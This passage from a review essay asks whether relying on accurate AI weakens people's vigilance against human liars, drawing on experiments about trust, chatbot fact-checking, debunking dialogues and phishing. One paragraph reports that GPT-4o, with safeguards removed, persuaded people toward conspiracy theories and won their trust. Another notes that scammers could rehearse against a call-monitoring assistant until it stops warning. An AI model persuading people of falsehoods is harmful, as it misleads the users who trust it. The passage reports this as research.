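Gierth and Bromme then tried a more realistic case, in which a speaker misreads statistics in his own favour. They used a kind of table that most people misread. For example, 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 do not, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 do not. Drug A has more recoveries, but only two-thirds of its patients recovered, compared with three-quarters for drug B. Participants saw such a table about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet from a man who wrongly claimed that it supported his position. Depending on the version,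 he was a university scientist, a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer, and he argued either for or against chocolate milk.

Overall, 43% of the participants read the table correctly, which is worse than guessing. About a third got it right when the lobbyist argued against his own product, compared with just over half when he argued for it, and the odds of a correct answer were 2.31 times as high in the second case. The direction of the argument made no clear difference for the scientist or the insurance spokesman. So participants looked harder when a lobbyist's claim served his interests, rather than simply distrusting lobbyists. Those who read the table correctly in that case were also more inclined to think he had meant to deceive.

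This is about as specific as vigilance could be, but the evidence is thin. The lobbyist result comes from 107 people. Gierth and Bromme did not test whether the lobbyist's effect differed from the scientist's, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance could easily produce the gap. The benefit also depended on skill with numbers, which people still need even if suspicion makes them try harder. Under their fitted model, nearly nine in ten people with top marks on a six-question numeracy test would catch the lobbyist's misreading when it served his interests, but fewer than half would when he argued against his product. For people who scored three, the effect reverses, with 17% correct when the misreading served him and 30% when it didn't, though these estimates are very uncertain.

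Gierth and Bromme also found a more basic difficulty. A few minutes after the tweet, they asked participants what the man's profession was, and only 293 of the 507 people they had recruited chose correctly from four options. The results above cover only those 293. People can't keep track of how reliable a source is if they didn't notice it, and on a real social media feed the poster's profession is often harder to find than it was in this experiment.

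### The same people with a chatbot and a search engine

In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched people check claims from an AI and from ordinary websites in a single sitting. Thirty participants, aged 18 to 39, had to advise a friend on whether to buy a costly detox kit, and then on a second question of their choice, such as whether children should take Ritalin. They researched each question with both Google and Bing-Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that cited its sources. Half used the chatbot first for the detox question, and everyone switched the order for the second question.

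On Google, all thirty participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official sites such as the Ministry of Health, even when these were not the first results. With the chatbot they checked less independently. Half clicked on its links, mainly to see whether it had summarised the pages fairly, so they were checking it against sources it had picked. Twelve judged the chatbot by whether the names in its list of sources looked respectable. Twelve also said, in effect, that they trusted it because it was a machine, and one asked, "What do I know compared to it?" No one asked the chatbot what expertise its sources had, although the researchers had shown them that they could.

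These participants were less vigilant with the chatbot but kept checking websites in the same session, even if they had just used the chatbot. This is what the ledger view predicts. However, not all of their habits were specific to a source. On both platforms, the same sixteen participants looked for information that would confirm what they already believed. Careless habits of this kind seem to belong to the person, so if long use of an AI encouraged one, the person might bring it to other sources too.

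The sessions took place in the summer of 2023, and most participants had little experience with AI chatbots, so the sessions could not show the effects of years of use. The participants also knew researchers were watching them, which probably made them more careful. The platforms have since become harder to tell apart. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew study of 900 American adults, who were less likely to click on Google's results when an AI summary appeared above them. A person who keeps one standard for AI and another for search results will have trouble applying them to a page that contains both.

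### What to expect of a stranger

All of these experiments gave people some information about each source, such as a puppet's record or a man's employer. A listener has no such information about a fraudster who phones her, so she has to judge him by her default expectation of strangers. Years of using an AI could have shifted that default even if she discriminates perfectly among the sources she knows.

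How far it shifts depends on what she averages. Take again the listener with d′ = 1, who hears from people whose claims are false 20% of the time and catches 19% of the falsehoods. Suppose she knows twenty such people and starts using an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. She might form her default in one of three ways.

| How she forms her default for strangers | Share of a stranger's claims she expects to be false | Falsehoods she catches |
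|---|---|---|
| From people only, because she thinks of the AI as a different kind of thing | 20% | 19% |
| From all her sources, with the AI as one among 21 | 19.1% | 17% |
| From all the claims she hears, half of which come from the AI | 11% | under 6% |

In all three cases, she could still keep accurate track of how reliable each source she knows is, and she would give the same answers in an experiment that compared two familiar sources. Only a test with an unfamiliar source, after long exposure to a reliable one, would distinguish the cases.

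Evolution doesn't settle which is right. A fixed default would suit a species that always lived among equally honest neighbours, but people move between honest and dishonest settings, and those who can adjust do better. In *Effective filtering*, Grodniewicz discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. Ella, a teenager, has friends who rarely lie and do it badly, so she usually notices. Then her family moves, and many pupils at her new school lie often and well. Her skill hasn't declined, but it is no longer enough. Grodniewicz supposes that it would start to adapt after a couple of months. Unlike Ella, AI users remain among ordinary people throughout, though they learn only from the lies they discover.

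According to Harkness (2020), citing Mercier's book, the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi found that the participants who most readily thought others could be trusted were also the best at working out who deserved it. So people can be trusting by default and still judge well whom to trust. Harkness attributes this to people learning to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes being let down. An AI that is right 98% of the time offers few such lessons, and those are about software rather than people. It is also possible that people who judge others well are more trusting because trust is less risky for them, in which case the finding is weak evidence about how trust affects judgment.

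Even a person who judges each source's reliability separately has to decide what counts as one source. If she treats all AI systems as one source, her trust in a reliable one would not carry over to a salesman, but it would carry over to a less reliable chatbot.

### Whether the ledgers are any good

Mercier and Levy both infer from the success of communication that people judge speakers fairly well. Michaelian accepts that people monitor speakers for deception, but not that they do so effectively. People are barely better than chance at judging whether strangers are lying, and the cues they rely on are mostly useless. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. But of 46 studies that tested this, five found that liars avert their gaze more than truth-tellers, six found that they do so less, and 35 found no relationship. Michaelian concludes that testimony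 is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest, and that listeners' vigilance contributes only a little.

Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, accepts that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance tracks truth. When researchers asked adults and even children to rate politicians' competence from photographs, the ratings predicted election results with over 70% accuracy, although faces reveal nothing about intelligence. Shieber thinks that vigilance began as attention to rank, which other social animals share. Monkeys, for example, will give something up to look at pictures of higher-ranking monkeys. He argues that human vigilance still serves status more than knowledge.

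Neither philosopher shows that trust in one source affects trust in another. Someone could judge each acquaintance separately but rely on poor cues, such as faces and manners. If the philosophers are right, though, the claim that vigilance toward other sources stays intact is much less reassuring, because that vigilance never gave much protection.

The psychologist Dan Sperber, who led the original paper on vigilance, answered Michaelian in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). He agrees that speakers are mostly honest but argues that this is largely because listeners are vigilant. Listeners sometimes catch lies, which makes lying risky because a liar who is caught loses his reputation. Grodniewicz develops this reply by separating what a listener can do during a conversation from what listeners achieve over time. During a conversation, a quick check on content stops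 only blatant errors, such as the claim that soft soap is edible, and does almost nothing against plausible falsehoods. People usually discover lies later, from a confession or contradicting evidence. By then it is too late to protect whoever believed the lie, but the discovery can still deter future lies.

Grodniewicz supports this with an analysis by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, who combined data from 429 experiments with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. Participants rolled a die or did a similar task, and the experimenters paid them according to the number they reported. Participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. According to Abeler and colleagues, people wanted both to be honest and to appear honest. Only the wish to appear honest depends on vigilant listeners, so the result supports Michaelian about as well as Sperber. Reputation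 is also an imperfect guide. Shieber quotes a concession from Sperber and colleagues that people often accept a reputation only because others already have.

Still, if the reply is right that later checking and the threat of exposure are the main protections against falsehood, a person who becomes less alert remains partly protected by others who check, and her own lapse does little harm. That protection would weaken if many people became less alert at once, even if each of them judged known sources as well as before. It is weakest against an anonymous caller, who has no reputation to lose and will not call again. The listener can only compare his story with what she knows or can look up during the call.

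## The case that reliable AI leaves people better protected overall

People who rely on AI may get worse at spotting falsehoods themselves and still believe fewer of them, if the AI judges claims better than they do. Similarly, drivers who depend on satellite navigation may read maps badly but get lost less often than their parents did. On this view, what matters is how often people end up deceived, and their unaided judgment matters only when they can't consult the AI.

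There are three arguments that reliable AI leaves people better protected overall. People can ask an AI about others' claims whenever they like. Accurate answers also add to what they know, so later falsehoods look less plausible. And they can check what other people say against a reliable source, which helps them learn who is unreliable. These arguments are compatible with the erosion view, since people's unaided skill at spotting falsehoods could fall while they were deceived less. The dispute is therefore partly about how much skill people lose and how much protection they gain.

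### How often she would have to ask

Suppose that a person once caught a share u0 of the deceptions she met, and that after years of relying on AI she catches only u1 on her own. When she consults the AI, she catches a share a. If she consults it on a share s of deceptions, she catches s·a + (1 − s)·u1 of them overall. She is better off than she was at the start if that exceeds u0, which means that

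s > (u0 − u1) / (a − u1)

If u0 = 0.60, u1 = 0.45 and a = 0.85 (illustrative values, not measurements), she has to consult the AI on more than 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, of deceptions. If she consults it on half of them, she catches 65%, and if she consults it on a quarter, she catches 55%.

| Case | u0 | u1 | a | Share she must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values above | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 37.5% |
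| Little skill lost | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 16.7% |
| Much skill lost | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 54.5% |
| Weaker AI | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 75% |
| Stronger AI | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 30% |

If a person's own skill at catching falsehoods has not declined, any use of an AI that catches more than they do helps. Once that skill has declined, consulting the AI can make up for the loss only if it catches at least as many falsehoods as the person used to catch alone.

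The formula counts only lies caught, so an adviser that called everything a lie would score perfectly. It also assumes that the deceptions she asks about are typical, but people are more likely to ask about claims that already bother them. In the extreme case, she asks only about the 45% of deceptions she would have caught anyway and accepts the AI's verdict. That 45% is above the break-even share, but she catches only 85% of it, or about 38% of all deceptions, which is worse than not asking. An AI helps most with lies that don't seem suspicious, which she has the least reason to ask about.

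### Whether the answers help

Current chatbots handle false claims in public circulation fairly well. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots and search engines about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But that same month, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims online, in some cases even after it had published its own articles on them.

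Accurate AI verdicts protect people only if they also improve readers' judgment. DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. The chatbot correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but participants became no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. They believed true headlines less when the chatbot wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure. Fact-checks written by people did help. The model is long out of date, so its error rate means little now, but the experiment illustrates how an AI can identify nearly all falsehoods without making people better at recognizing them.

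In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles, some written by people, some by GPT-2 (an early language model) and some by both. They estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and then gave a final answer. On average, students moved 59% of the way toward the AI's estimate, compared with 33% toward a fellow student's.

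They had little reason to prefer the AI. Its estimates scored 72.1% for accuracy and the students' scored 71.9%, on a scale where answering "50" every time would have scored 60.3%. Those who saw the AI's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, and those who saw a student's improved from 71.3% to 72.7%. Both groups ended up more accurate than their first answers or the advice, probably because averaging two imperfect estimates cancels some of the errors in each. If so, people lose part of the benefit when they stop forming their own view. When the AI's advice was poor, it was less likely than a student's to lead to an improvement.

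The students judged who had written an article, not whether it was true, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to false news. But even modest help with such judgments could be worth having, because people do badly without it. Fu and Hanaki cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people's average accuracy at detecting deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real content, was about 56%, and only 52% for text.

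### Whether people ask

The Osaka students saw the advice whether they wanted it or not. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, let some participants choose whether to see an algorithm's verdict. Participants judged short written statements about weekend plans, half of which were lies, and the algorithm was right about two-thirds of the time. Only about a third of those given the choice asked for its verdict. Those who did usually followed it when it flagged a lie, although people without the algorithm had called fewer than one in five statements a lie.

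A third is just under the break-even share of 37.5%, but the closeness is a coincidence because that figure came from invented values. A weaker detector would need more use to break even. The experiment is more useful as a warning that people may not consult a tool even when it is on the screen and they know that half of what they are reading is false. Reluctance to accuse anyone may explain some of this, and asking a chatbot privately carries less social risk. People have also become much more used to asking AI things since then, although in ordinary life nobody prompts them to check each statement.

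### What accurate answers leave behind

The knowledge argument doesn't require people to consult an AI at the right moment, because they can still use what they learned last year when a stranger calls. If the argument is right, u1 in the formula could stay level or even rise. The best evidence that AI can change what people believe comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers described a theory and their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence that addressed those reasons, while a control group talked to the model about something else. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

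The basic finding looks sound, although the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. That September they released a corrected version, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which still shows a reduction of about 20% among 2,044 believers, lasting two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

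Whether it supports the knowledge argument depends on why people changed their minds. If they just deferred to a machine, they might be no better equipped afterwards. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed possible causes one at a time. In the standard dialogue, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. They detected no difference when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate or roughly halved the length of the replies, though the experiment could have detected only large differences.

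People who trusted AI more moved further, but those with fairly low trust still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the dialogues worked even on participants who thought the AI was human. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 election lost more confidence in that claim after a dialogue than after a bare statement that it was incorrect. These results suggest that people were weighing reasons, unlike the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments who adopted a chatbot's wrong answers. But most believers kept their belief. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23% of those who began by thinking their theory more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control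 group.

Protecting people against the next false claim is a harder test of such a conversation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran dialogues between people and an AI in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, after a gunman was found on Trump's property, the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about the new incident. Those who had debated the first attempt with the AI had about half the control groups' odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people.

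A larger repeat of the study, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, was less encouraging. Among 872 believers who returned for a follow-up, the dialogue had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but the effect fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. They call the evidence for carry-over suggestive, which seems right.

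These follow-ups also do not distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in threshold, because they asked people about conspiracies but did not test whether they still accepted well-founded suspicions. Someone who had learned to spot a bad argument would score the same as someone who had just become readier to accept official accounts, and the second person would do worse when officials really were hiding something. The conversations were short, about seven minutes in the first of these experiments, and researchers had recruited people to have them. Costello and colleagues concede that getting people to discuss conspiracies with an AI at all is a substantial challenge. These experiments do not measure what years of ordinary questions about medicine or tax would add to a person's knowledge.

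The board game Go offers evidence over a longer period. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions after AI surpassed humans at the game. They also tried more new moves, and these tended to be better than the new moves players had tried before. Since players choose their own moves at the board, this is a gain in unaided performance. But professionals study the programs' play intensively and get feedback from every game they lose. A person who reads an AI's answer about her pension and then closes the window does no such study and gets no such feedback. Go also doesn't test whether people can detect false information, because both players can see the whole board.

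Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, cite the Go result but show that people also learn an AI's mistakes. They asked 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue by judging which of two colours was more common. Half the students had advice from a simulated AI that was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on every image of one type. After the advice stopped, these students still made more errors on that type than students who had never had advice. They got no feedback during the task, so they could not easily discover the AI's fault. A system that is wrong only 2% of the time has fewer mistakes to pass on, but if those mistakes cluster in one subject, its users may come to find true claims about that subject implausible.

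Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told GPT-4o to argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version had similar effects in both directions. Participants misled by the version without safeguards rated its arguments more highly than those it corrected did, and their trust in AI rose more.

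So people could not have judged from their impressions of an AI whether it was helping them. Three results support the optimistic view. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect to 4.6 points and left the debunking effect at 11. GPT-5.2, a later model, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. The protection therefore depends on who controls the model and what they have told it to do, and users usually can't see either.

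### Checking people against a benchmark

People usually discover lies late, if at all, and a reliable AI could shorten the delay. Suppose that a financial adviser is either careful, with 5% of his claims false, or careless, with 40% false, and that his client thinks the two equally likely. She checks five of his claims with the AI and finds two false. That result is about sixteen times as likely if he is careless, so she should now be about 94% sure that he is. She didn't need to notice anything in his manner, and she can use what she learned the next time he offers her a product, even if she doesn't check what he says about it. If enough clients did this, carelessness and lying would both become riskier, and Sperber thinks this kind of risk keeps speakers honest.

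An AI is a useful benchmark for judging a person only if it is more accurate than that person on the subject in question. In the voting-information tests that McQue reported, about 14% of the AI answers were wrong or out of date. If an election clerk is wrong 2% of the time, most disagreements between the clerk and the AI will come from the AI's errors, and a voter who trusts the AI will conclude that the clerk is unreliable.

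People may also not accept an AI's answer as a benchmark when it contradicts their views. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate. How credible they found the process depended mainly on their prior views and experience, including how far they already accepted the scientific consensus and how familiar they were with ChatGPT. The study measured credibility judgments, and no experiment seems to have tested whether checking one person's claims against an AI makes people better at choosing whom to believe afterwards.

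Many of the most harmful lies are also about private facts. An AI can tell a woman whether a bank would ever ask for her password, but it usually can't tell her whether her business partner has paid the supplier.

### Deceivers who choose the telephone

A reader who finds a dubious cure on a website has time to paste it into a chatbot, but a caller claiming to be from her bank's fraud department can tell her that money is leaving her account and that she must not hang up. Deceivers choose how to approach people, so they can choose situations in which people don't consult an AI. This is the most serious problem for the net-protection view, because the share s in the formula depends on the deceivers' choices as well as the reader's.

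Suppose she consults the AI on 60% of the written deceptions she receives and on none that come by phone. If a quarter of all deceptions come by phone, she consults it on 45% of the total and catches 63% overall, slightly more than the 60% she caught before she had an AI. If deceivers then use the phone for three-quarters of their deceptions, she consults the AI on only 15% of the total and catches 51% overall, even though her habits and the AI's reliability haven't changed.

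Counting deceptions can also mislead, because someone can be fooled less often and still lose more money. Suppose she faces 100 deceptions, half of which would cost her $10 each and half $1,000, and she asks the AI about all the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones. At her old skill level, 40 would have succeeded and cost her $20,200. Now only 35 succeed, but they cost her $27,575, over a third more.

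But an assistant could listen all the time, so she wouldn't have to think of asking. In 2024 Google began to offer something similar on its Pixel phones, a feature that analyses calls as they happen and warns the user when a conversation resembles a scam. An always-on assistant would also deal with the earlier problem that people ask mainly about what they already suspect.

However, the assistant would have to flag very few honest calls. Suppose one call in 200 is fraudulent, and the assistant flags 85% of the fraudulent calls and 2% of the honest ones. In 1,000 calls, it will flag about four fraudulent calls and twenty honest ones. Fewer than one warning in five will be right, and she will probably learn to ignore them. If it flags only 0.1% of honest calls, about four warnings in five will be right. Fraudsters would also adapt, by talking her into switching the assistant off or by rehearsing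 against a copy of it until it gave no warning.

If the assistant covered every channel and still caught the stipulated 85% of deceptions, her own skill would no longer affect the total. If it covered only 80% of deceptions, she would still catch 77% overall with its help, even with her unaided rate reduced to 45%. That figure would fall as deceivers moved to settings the assistant could not monitor, such as a conversation on the doorstep with the phone in another room.

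## Whether expecting truth from one source raises belief in others

Expecting truth from a reliable AI makes people easier for others to deceive only if that expectation carries over to what other people tell them. Researchers have tested this kind of carry-over mainly with news headlines, in short experiments that involve no AI.

### Feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the most direct test. Orchinik, Martel, Rand and Bhui randomly assigned each participant a news feed of either mostly true or mostly false headlines. Both groups made more mistakes about the rarer kind of headline and fewer about the common kind. Participants who had seen many true headlines were more likely to believe the next false one, and those who had seen many false headlines were more likely to dismiss the next true one. The researchers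 preregistered the first, large experiment and then replicated it with incentives.

A listener who adjusted her threshold to the share of false headlines in the feed would behave exactly this way. Suppose her d′ is 1 and she uses the best threshold for a feed in which a quarter, half or three-quarters of the headlines are false.

| Headlines that are false | Best threshold | True headlines she rejects | False headlines she accepts |
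|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.60 | 5% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
| 75% | −0.60 | 73% | 5% |

In either lopsided feed she misjudges 22% of the headlines, compared with 31% if she kept the threshold that suits an even mix. Most of her mistakes are on the rare kind because she sensibly favors the common one when unsure. These figures assume that she adjusts fully to the feed, which real people probably don't.

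Participants also made their mistakes about the rarer headlines faster, which is a clue to the cause. Psychologists often model a decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, in this case "true" and "false". A reader who expects truth starts nearer the "true" boundary, so a little misleading evidence can carry her across it quickly. A reader who had become worse at telling the difference would gather useful evidence more slowly, and her mistakes would tend to come later. The four researchers modelled how participants reached their answers and traced the effect to intuitive responses that work like Bayesian priors, the expectations a person holds before considering a particular headline. In signal detection terms, the feeds seem to have changed people's thresholds rather than their sensitivity.

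If that is right, people should be most at risk when they have to answer at once, as in an urgent call about a bank account. This is a guess, because no one in these experiments was under that kind of pressure.

The most important result for AI users is that people's intuitions persisted to some degree when the setting changed. In *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, a thesis on the first experiment, Orchinik (2024) concluded that the intuitions spill over into new environments. The later paper by all four researchers more cautiously reports "some persistence". Both describe the kind of carry-over the erosion view needs, and it happens with trust as well as suspicion. Nguyen's car crash and Levy's newly wary reviewer had left open whether an expectation of truth would spread, because both were cases of suspicion spreading.

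The size of the loss depends on how much of the pooling persists. In the earlier example, when the listener pooled the AI's claims with people's, the share of people's falsehoods she caught fell from 19% to under 6%, a loss that would be obvious. If the rate of true claims she expected from people moved only a tenth of the way toward the AI's rate, she would still catch 16%, and the loss would be hard to detect in an experiment.

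How long the effect lasts depends on how much weight the listener gives to recent experience. Suppose she starts out expecting 2% of everyone's claims to be false, as with the AI's, and each new claim from a person moves her expectation 5% of the way toward what she has just observed. On average, she will close half the gap between 2% and people's actual rate of false claims after about 14 claims. But if she weighs every claim she has ever heard equally, and has had 10,000 answers from the AI, then after 100 claims from people, 20 of them false, she will still expect only 2.2% to be false. People probably give recent experience more weight, which would make recovery quick. Both calculations assume that she finds out which claims were false, but with human liars she often won't.

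Orchinik argues that because the news most Americans consume is overwhelmingly true, belief in the occasional false story may be a by-product of a sound adaptation to a good environment. The accuracy of that news also limits how much a reliable AI could reduce people's alertness. If only 5% of the claims a person hears are false, her best threshold for rejecting a claim is already so high that, with d′ = 1, she catches fewer than one falsehood in a hundred. An AI that brought the overall rate down to 3.5% would raise the threshold further, but her detection rate could hardly fall any lower. Reliable AI should make the most difference to people whose other sources are quite often wrong and who had adjusted to that.

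Base rates are also only part of how people judge truth. In a review, Brashier and Marsh (2020) describe people as drawing on base rates, on feelings such as how easily a statement comes to mind, and on whether the statement fits what they remember. A listener who expects truth from everyone can still reject a claim that contradicts something she knows. Her expectation matters more for claims she knows nothing about, which competent fraudsters will tend to choose.

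### Two politicians in one feed

People can carry expectations from one feed to the next without pooling everything they hear. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) studied the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly, which psychologists usually treat as a bias. They argue that this tendency makes sense when the source is credible and only sometimes wrong, because an honest source is more likely to repeat a truth than an error. Repetition by a source that is usually wrong should add little to belief.

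In the first experiment, 4,966 people saw 16 headlines over three rounds and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. Twelve of the 16 were true in the high-quality feed, compared with four in the low-quality feed. Participants then rated their belief in 18 headlines, some new and some repeated. Repetition raised belief by 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, and the quality of the feed changed that effect by 1.5 points. So people noticed how accurate their feed was, without being asked to judge whether the headlines were true, and used that when deciding how much weight to give a repeated claim.

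The second experiment is closer to the question of separate sources. It showed 2,484 participants a single mixed series of statements, half by Joe Biden and half by Donald Trump, and half of each man's statements were true. Trust in the speaker predicted the effect of repetition better than how plausible, familiar or surprising the statement was. People who read both politicians therefore didn't treat them as equally credible. This supports the view that vigilance is specific to each source, but it was about the easiest case for such vigilance, because participants had formed their opinions of the two men over years. Few people have as firm an opinion of a new acquaintance or a stranger on the phone.

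Experience with one source might even push judgments of another in the opposite direction. The title of a preprint by Levari, Martel and colleagues, *Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible*, describes a contrast effect. If people also judge claims by comparison with very good ones, someone used to an AI's accurate answers might find a salesman's claims less convincing than before. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI, but the possibility makes the direction of any carry-over uncertain, as well as its size.

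### Rare attacks in an inbox

Studies of searches for rare targets suggest another way that a good record could make people less alert. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested this effect with email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 messages that contained sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

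A sensible reader would also show part of that decline. The table gives the share of attacks that a fairly skilled reader (d′ = 2) would catch if she always used the best threshold for her inbox. It covers the case where missing an attack is as bad as rejecting a genuine message and the case where it is 100 times as bad.

| Share of emails that are attacks | Attacks among 300 emails | Caught, equal costs | Caught, missed attack 100 times as costly |
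|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 62% | over 99% |
| 5% | 15 | 32% | 97% |
| 1% | 3 | 10% | 84% |

If she treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, she misses nine attacks in ten at the lowest attack rate, even though her skill and effort haven't dropped. If missing an attack is much worse than a false alarm, her detection still falls, but much less. Sawyer and Hancock describe the prevalence effect as a larger decline than the rarity of the signals would account for, so a change in threshold may not explain all of it. At their lowest rate, each participant saw only three attacks, too few to measure any one person's sensitivity well.

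The inbox experiment doesn't test whether expectations carry over from one source to another, because people had to spot the attacks in the same stream of email where attacks were rare. It is more relevant to AI that filters what reaches people. Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", in which automation makes attacks rarer and people then become more likely to miss those that remain. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review of research on phishing and similar frauds, draws the same conclusion from this experiment and related work by Kaivanto. It also cites a social media study by Redmiles and colleagues, in which users in countries with more spam were 59% less likely to click on it. That comparison is weaker evidence, since countries differ in many other ways.

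Under the paradox, each remaining attack is more likely to succeed, but the total number of successful attacks can still fall. Suppose that the reader with d′ = 2, who weighs both kinds of error equally, gets 1,000 emails, 200 of them attacks. She will fall for about 76. If a filter removes all but eight of the attacks, she will fall for about seven. Even if every remaining attack fooled her, any filter that removed more than 62% of them would leave her better off. This example is the most favourable case for net protection because the filter works without her having to ask.

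Attackers can respond, though. The attacks that get past a good filter are probably the better ones, and one of them may target her employer's payroll. Sawyer and Hancock also consider attackers who deliberately keep attacks rare until people stop looking for them.

### When suspicion spreads

If expectations carry over between sources, seeing many falsehoods should make people doubt true claims as well. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) asked 2,735 Americans to rate the accuracy of about 18 true and false news items each. Depending on the group, between 17% and 83% of the items were false (about three to fifteen items). People who saw more false news trusted the news less afterwards. This loss of trust extended beyond the items in the experiment, but someone can trust the news media less in general without rating a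 particular headline differently. The 2023 preprint also reports that people became more sceptical when judging news, though this finding is best treated as provisional.

Lee and colleagues directly tested how earlier claims affect later judgments. They showed 499 people health and science claims, with the false ones either in an unbroken run or mixed evenly with true ones. After a run of false claims, people were more likely to judge further information false, and they also became more accurate. Lee and colleagues interpret this as people adapting their vigilance to circumstances.

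The gain in accuracy could come from a shift in the threshold for belief as well as from greater sensitivity, since a person who was too trusting for the setting will do better once she expects more falsehoods. Likewise, a long run of true answers could make an overly suspicious person more accurate where lies are rare.

Warnings can change people's expectations even without exposure to falsehood. In some experiments, fact-checks, media literacy tips and warnings about misinformation lowered people's belief in accurate news as well as false news. But *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions* describes an experiment in the Netherlands and Belgium with literacy messages that mentioned "fake news", "reliable news" or both. All three kinds made people more resistant to misinformation without a general loss of trust in accurate news, and the mixed message was particularly effective.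 Describing what reliable news looks like, as well as what to avoid, may help readers tell accurate news from false news, whereas a warning alone may only make them more doubtful.

Many AI products carry a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. If these notices work like the cruder warnings, users might come to doubt other sources too. But users are at least as likely to stop reading the notices.

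People can also come to follow a trusted system's warnings without checking them. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) put erroneous warning labels on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 people. Participants relied on the labels when deciding what to trust, even when the labels were wrong. Horne and Nevo argue that people learned this habit from real labels, which are written by humans and mostly correct, and that it can carry over to settings where labels are wrong more often. The experiments measured the reliance, but this explanation for it is Horne and Nevo's interpretation. The explanation describes a habit of deferring to one kind of signal, so it is more relevant to trust in a weaker AI model than to belief in a human liar.

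Readers who know that a system labels false headlines may also assume that an unlabeled headline has passed a check. Similarly, a user whose assistant listens for scams could take its silence during a call as a sign that the caller is honest.

### From headlines to human liars

No published study appears to have measured how well people detect other people's lies after a period of using a reliable AI. The closest evidence comes from the headline experiments, in which people quickly learned what share of the headlines was false, applied that expectation to the next headline, and kept some of it when the setting changed. So people do come to expect truth, as the erosion view claims, at least within news.

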